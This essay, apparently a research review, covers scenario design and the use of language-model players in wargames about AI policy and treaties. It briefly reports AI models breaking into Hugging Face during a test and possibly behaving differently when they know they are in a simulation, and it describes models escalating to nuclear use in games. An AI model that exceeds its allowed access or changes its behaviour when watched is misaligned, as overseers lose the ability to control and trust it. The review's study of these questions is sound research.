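The example also shows why people should be careful with the rule, which ignores how likely the fifth scenario is. If the first four are equally likely, the treaty has a higher average score than racing as long as the chance of the fifth is below about 6 percent. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that minimax regret can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and that people can manipulate it. In this example, an opponent of the treaty could do so by getting one far-fetched scenario onto the list.

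They recommend including doubtful scenarios at first, because a missing scenario harms their method more than an impossible one does. If a scenario decides the result, people should examine it closely and remove it if it is implausible. For the treaty, they would ask chip engineers whether anyone could train advanced AI on so few chips, which is a much narrower question than how the next ten years of AI will go. If the engineers put the chance at 1 percent, the government could reasonably sign the treaty. If they put it at 20 percent, the government should at least redesign the inspections.

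### How much the choice of scenarios matters

In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) tested whether different sets of scenarios lead to the same decision. They used a standard exercise about a town that releases pollution into a lake, and scored the town's possible pollution limits with different sets of scenarios. The choice of scenarios greatly changed how robust each limit appeared, but it had a fairly small effect on how the limits ranked, so a town that used a different set would probably have made a similar choice.

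Other studies are less encouraging. McPhail and colleagues describe earlier research on airport planning, in which a fixed plan did better when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand and an adaptable plan did better when they covered a wide one. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examined reservoir management in Tanzania's Rufiji River basin and found that the most robust solutions differed in important ways between groups of climate scenarios.

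The lake exercise is also an easier test than AI strategy would be. All its sets of scenarios used the same model of the lake and varied the same five quantities, such as how quickly pollution disappears naturally, so no set left out a factor that another included. In the treaty example, by contrast, the ranking changed because the first four scenarios lacked a factor. The lake results suggest that designers need not worry much about whether to set the rate of theft at one in three or one in four, but they don't show that a ranking would hold up if designers missed a factor altogether.

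Some planners try to avoid the problem by testing policies over a wide range of conditions without judging which are likely. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* points out that this involves hidden assumptions about how wide the range is and whether the uncertain factors are independent. Varying the six assumptions in the AI table has the same flaw. If designers treat them as independent, they will play fast research with eight leading companies as often as with two, although very fast research might well drive most companies out of the business.

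### Whether anyone can design useful scenarios

The commenter thought it "incredibly hard" to design scenarios that would produce useful output. If useful output means a forecast, that seems right, and playing more scenarios does not make it much easier. A hundred games with different assumptions produce a hundred outcomes, but there is no way to tell which to expect. If 60 of them end in war, that 60 percent mostly reflects which assumptions the designers chose.

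Designing a scenario to test a policy is easier because designers don't have to work out what the future will be like. They can start from the policy and ask what would make it fail, as Lempert and colleagues do when they search for futures in which a policy does much worse than the best alternative. A scenario in which a country hides its chips is useful to supporters of a treaty even if it is unlikely, because they can learn from it what inspectors need to look for.

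Varying the assumptions between games can also show which ones affect the outcome. If a treaty's survival depends on whether inspectors catch at least half of all cheats, but not on how easy theft is, then researchers should study inspections before espionage. This partly answers the complaint that AI games are speculative, because designers who still do not know the true values can learn which ones they need to find out.

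Some assumptions are much harder to vary than others. A designer can quickly change the odds of a theft, but she has to write a new game to find out what happens if AI progress does not follow a technology tree at all. Lempert and colleagues make a similar point about computer models, where different relationships between factors are harder to explore automatically than different numbers. Designers will therefore tend to vary the numbers and leave the structure alone, even when they are more likely to be wrong about the structure.

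A set of scenarios, like a game, needs authors who disagree. Designers would probably learn less from fifty versions of a race between the United States and China than from five scenarios by people such as an economist who expects AI to spread slowly or an Indian official who does not think the two superpowers will decide everything.

A government that knows its list of scenarios is incomplete can still prefer policies it can change later. Lempert and colleagues found that no fixed strategy was robust in their example, about economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, and they recommend strategies that respond to new information. The treaty could require its members to meet whenever somebody trains a powerful model with unusually few chips. The members would not need to have predicted how this happened, but they would need to notice it in time. Even then, a treaty that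 took a year to amend would fail if a country could turn its hidden chips into a decisive lead within three months.

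## Using language models to play more games

Organisers who rely on human players would need decades to try every combination of even six assumptions. Some people therefore want to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do the work instead. A language model can play a role, rule on the moves or write the scenario, all without breaks.

### How Snow Globe plays a turn

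Snow Globe is a free program that does all three jobs. It comes from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works for American intelligence agencies, and the CIA has helped to test it. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* describes the design. In the game with two governments and two companies, a turn would go roughly like this:

1. The organiser writes a scenario, or gives the "control", the program's facilitator, a short prompt and lets it write one. She also writes a persona for each player, such as a security minister who distrusts the other country.
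2. The program sends each player its persona, the history of the game so far and a question: "What action or actions do you take in response?" If spies have secretly copied an AI system, the victim's history leaves that out.
3. Each player answers in ordinary prose without seeing the other answers. If several players form a team, a leader combines their answers into one.
4. The control receives all the plans, with an instruction to weave them into a story of what happens over the next month or year. Adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" produces events that no player planned, such as riots.
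5. The program adds the story to the history, and the next turn begins.

The answers are partly random, so no two runs are identical. A person can take over any of the roles through a web page.

Nobody rolls a die in the fourth step. If the control writes that the spies succeeded in the theft, there is no one-in-three rule for a critic to object to, although the model must have some tendency towards success or failure. The organiser could estimate that tendency by running the turn a few hundred times and counting the successful thefts, or she could have ordinary software roll a die and give the control the result. The control has other faults, such as repeating itself from turn to turn and inventing plans that the players never made.

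The CIA and In-Q-Tel have used the program more cautiously, to give human players assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people worked on a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants that had temperaments such as Pacifist or Aggressor. Three quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. With six players, this implies that three of only four respondents said yes. The result is mildly encouraging about AI assistants, but the game did not test whether AI could replace the human players.

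### What faster games make possible

Snow Globe ran a short tabletop exercise about an AI accident in less than a minute on a home graphics card, while a small group of people would need 20 minutes or more. If a longer game took ten minutes and a hundred ran at once, an organiser could play all 729 combinations of six assumptions 20 times each in about a day.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, care as much about experimental control as about speed. They point out that human players have different backgrounds and vary from one day to the next, so a researcher can never repeat a human game exactly. With AI players, she can change one assumption and keep the model, personas and wording the same. She also gets a full record of every prompt and answer, though the explanations in that record may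 not reflect how the model produced its answers.

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* proposes training language models to play people who are hard to recruit for games. Senior officials rarely have a day to spare, and a Washington think tank will struggle to recruit anybody connected to the Chinese government. Wolfe (2026) writes in *Playing the Adversary* that few researchers have studied whether models can play such people well, because most of the interest in military AI has been in tools that help commanders decide.

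CSIS also complains that designers spend a lot of money on a single worst-case scenario that always ends in war. It suggests using AI to write a series of scenarios with different starting conditions. This is close to what the LessWrong commenter had in mind, and it is the least risky of the proposals because people can read each scenario and throw out the bad ones before anyone plays.

### How closely AI players resemble people

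The most detailed comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which put 214 people with backgrounds in national security and related research into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a confrontation near Taiwan between an aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they had to respond after learning that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They could choose from 21 actions over the two moves.

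Three OpenAI models then played the same game, 80 times for each set of instructions. Each model wrote the discussion of an imaginary six-person team and then the team's decisions. GPT-3.5 matched people's choices on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match only means that the researchers could not detect a difference, and with 48 human teams they could have missed real differences. It is also odd that GPT-3.5, the weakest model, matched people most often. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two to fire on the Chinese boats.

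The discussions were less convincing than the decisions. The simulated advisers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the whole team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" had no detectable effect on its actions. But the models chose more aggressive actions when they wrote a longer discussion first.

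All three models are now badly out of date, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to hold better discussions. Snow Globe's designers also dispute the finding about personalities. They had AI players, cast as hawks or doves, lead two fictional countries that both wanted the same province, and ran each pairing 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one game between two doves, four between a dove and a hawk, and 14 between two hawks.

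However, these personas were really goals. One hawk's instructions were to unify its people "even if it requires starting a war". An AI player that then starts a war is following instructions rather than showing an aggressive temperament, so both experiments may be right. Brennan and colleagues also found that a small model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards negotiation whatever its persona, and that GPT-3.5 did so less.

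### Where AI players' escalation comes from

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play the leaders of nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). According to Panda and Reddie, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 match-ups.

League and Dawson expected something similar when they put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a border crisis. The AI players set their own goals and avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again backed down. In a third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

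This suggests that a game's objectives may cause much of the escalation. Panda and Reddie instead blame the text that models learn from, which contains much more deterrence theory than writing about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments' public statements probably make this worse, since deterrence gives them a reason to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they are.

A model's later training could also matter, though the evidence is mixed. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, summarises a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which all five models escalated. The worst was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Payne, however, suspects that this training encourages escalation.

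League and Dawson played each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Unlike Payne's players, theirs also began without assigned goals and could write any move they liked instead of picking from a menu. They propose varying only those two features, with one model and one scenario, over a few hundred games, which would take human players years.

Designers of AI strategy games should want to know whether the goals they assign to players cause the results. If the role sheet for China's player sets the goal of reaching AGI first, that goal alone may cause a race. An organiser could check this cheaply before inviting people by having AI players run the game with and without the goal. The result might not carry over to human players, but she would know which line of the role sheet to worry about.

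### Simulated AI races and AI policies

Some researchers have used language models to simulate AI governance. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play a simple race between AI companies. In each round, each company chooses safe or unsafe development. An unsafe round moves it forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earns it more. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, but may lose everything. In the riskiest version, the chance of losing everything is 90 percent times the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development.

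The race lasts nine rounds on average. A company that takes one unsafe step in nine rounds will beat a rival that takes none, with only a 10 percent chance of losing everything. A model that takes one unsafe step in every race chooses unsafe development 11 percent of the time, the same rate as a model that plays eight races safely and chooses unsafe development in every round of the ninth.

Pham and colleagues found that models with similar averages behaved quite differently, for instance in how they responded to a rival's last move or to falling behind. Some could recall the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or working out the value of a choice. Giving models the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for their answers, could change their later choices even though the rules stayed the same. Pham and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether a model understands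 a game before interpreting its moves as strategy.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) checked simulations against real policies, using 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Models received only evidence from before each decision and had to predict who the policy would help or harm. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with predictions of benefits and harms weighted equally.

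Le and colleagues compared a single model that considered all 34 kinds of affected group at once, such as chipmakers and AI labs, with a setup in which a separate AI agent played each group. The separate agents scored 0.07 to 0.12 lower with all three models tested. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own changed the score by 0.02 at most, and 20 rounds of messages brought no consistent improvement.

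People in Green's experiments forecast conflicts much better when they acted them out, but surprisingly, the AI agents gained nothing from interacting. The tasks differed, since Green's participants forecast a decision and these agents judged the effects of one. The models were also fairly old, and another AI model had extracted the "correct" answers from the expert analyses. Still, anyone who cites Green to support games between AI players should first show that the advantage carries over.

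The agents' negotiations were not very persuasive either, and seem to have influenced partners more by suggesting an action than by arguing for it. Le and colleagues replayed 121 proposals that one agent had accepted from another. The agent took the suggested action 5.8 percent of the time without the proposal, 35.5 percent of the time with the partner's full argument, and 40.5 percent of the time when the researchers merely listed the action as an option.

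Training on past cases helped most. On a test with 12 broad groups, a small model trained this way scored 0.85, at least 0.17 higher than much larger models that had only received instructions. This is promising for simulations of ordinary AI regulation, but there are no past treaties about AGI to train on.

*NomicLaw* (2025) has AI agents propose laws for four dilemmas in AI governance and vote on them for points. The game leaves out most of the politics of a real legislature and is not meant to match real outcomes.

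### Objections to AI players, and the replies

Panda and Reddie think a game with only AI players is a "category error" if its organisers want to learn about people. Wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, which a language model doesn't have. They would use AI for other jobs, such as drafting scenarios, checking them for contradictions before play, helping the facilitator judge an unusual move, and searching hundreds of pages of debrief notes for patterns.

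*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 1979 argument by Brewer and Blair that computer simulations of crisis decisions may mislead policymakers because they leave out too much of reality.

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that AI will ever play open-ended games as professionals do. Human players hold grudges, favor some colleagues over others and forget things, and Cohen thinks this makes a game more like a real crisis. She argues that good designers care more about how players reach a decision than about who wins, so thousands of extra endings would be of little use to them. She also doubts that an AI player would keep a secret, given that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

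Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. An organiser can limit what a model leaks by running it on a computer with no network connection, and she can delete parts of its history to imitate forgetting. But she would have to decide what a tired minister forgets, and Cohen points out that nobody knows the pattern well. Cohen's point about process is the hardest to answer, because the models in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment did worst in the discussions.

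League and Dawson reply that critics should compare AI players with real human players, who are also biased and inconsistent. They also want to widen the definition of a wargame to cover any decision-maker, human or not. They expect officials to make more and more decisions with AI advice, so they think a game about such a government would be incomplete without the AI. CSIS published its case before Cohen wrote, so it does not answer her directly, but it keeps people in the game. It imagines officers planning against an AI adversary, with human designers testing where the adversary's logic fails.

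Better models will not necessarily make better substitutes for people. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and expect language models to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day. A model that plans better than any president would be a useful adviser, but having it play a president would give a misleading picture of what a real one would do. Matlin and colleagues also want more research on how to make these systems safe and explain their decisions, because militaries have already begun using them to think through real choices.

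The category error matters less in a game about AI, because one of the roles may be an AI system. People are badly suited to that role, while a language model's behaviour in it is at least evidence about a real AI. League and Dawson would call this a proper subject for a wargame, and Panda and Reddie accept that such games can teach us about models. But today's models may be a poor guide to AGI, and may behave differently when they know they are in a game, as the newer Claude models may have done in Anthropic's simulation of its security incidents.

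### What ten thousand runs would add

Running more games with the same model cannot correct its biases, just as playing more games with human players cannot correct a flawed rule. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times on a scale with a butcher's thumb on it.

Suppose an organiser uses AI players to estimate how long an AI treaty would last. Each run will be wrong partly because of luck, which differs from run to run, and partly because of a bias that every run shares. If the shared bias makes up a fraction *r* of the variance of these errors, then *n* runs are about as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* at 10 percent, 10,000 runs and a million runs are each about as informative as 10 independent ones.

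Using several models would help if their biases differed. With five models whose biases were unrelated, the 10,000 runs would be worth about 50 independent ones. If all five models shared half of that 10 percent, the runs would be worth only about 17, and adding more models could never raise that above 20. These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones for AGI until there are real events to compare with the games.

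The evidence suggests that some biases differ between companies' models and others are shared. Payne noticed that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had "personalities" much like those of their predecessors. In a study of nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's earlier Gemini models were ruthless, OpenAI's were cooperative and Anthropic's Claude was flexible. Swapping one company's model for another's can therefore change how a player behaves. But all five models in Rivera's experiment escalated, and all three in Lamparth and colleagues' game were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon.

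Overlap in the models' training data is a particular worry for games about AGI. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, the AI player for France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever was happening in the game. AGI has no history for models to repeat, but people have written a great many forecasts, stories and forum posts about it, and models have probably been trained on the same ones. If 8,000 of 10,000 runs end in a race between the United States and China, the organiser may have learned mostly how often people write about such a race.

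Varying the instructions does not remove this bias, because the same model still responds to every version. It can show which assumptions the model's answers depend on, as long as the organiser also checks the effect of wording. For example, weak inspectors might raise the share of games in which AI players abandon a treaty by 30 percentage points. If rewording the rules without changing their meaning shifts that share by 25 points, the organiser should not conclude much about inspectors.

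AI players are more useful for finding ways a policy could fail, because a single run is enough to reveal one and a person can then judge whether it is realistic. An organiser could have them try to cheat on a draft treaty 10,000 times, read the few dozen most distinct methods, and give the plausible ones to human players. The organiser would still need people to suggest possibilities, since the agents in Le and colleagues' replay rarely took an action until somebody named it. If none of the runs includes hiding chips in an office building, for example, a chip engineer who suggests it will help more than another 10,000 runs.
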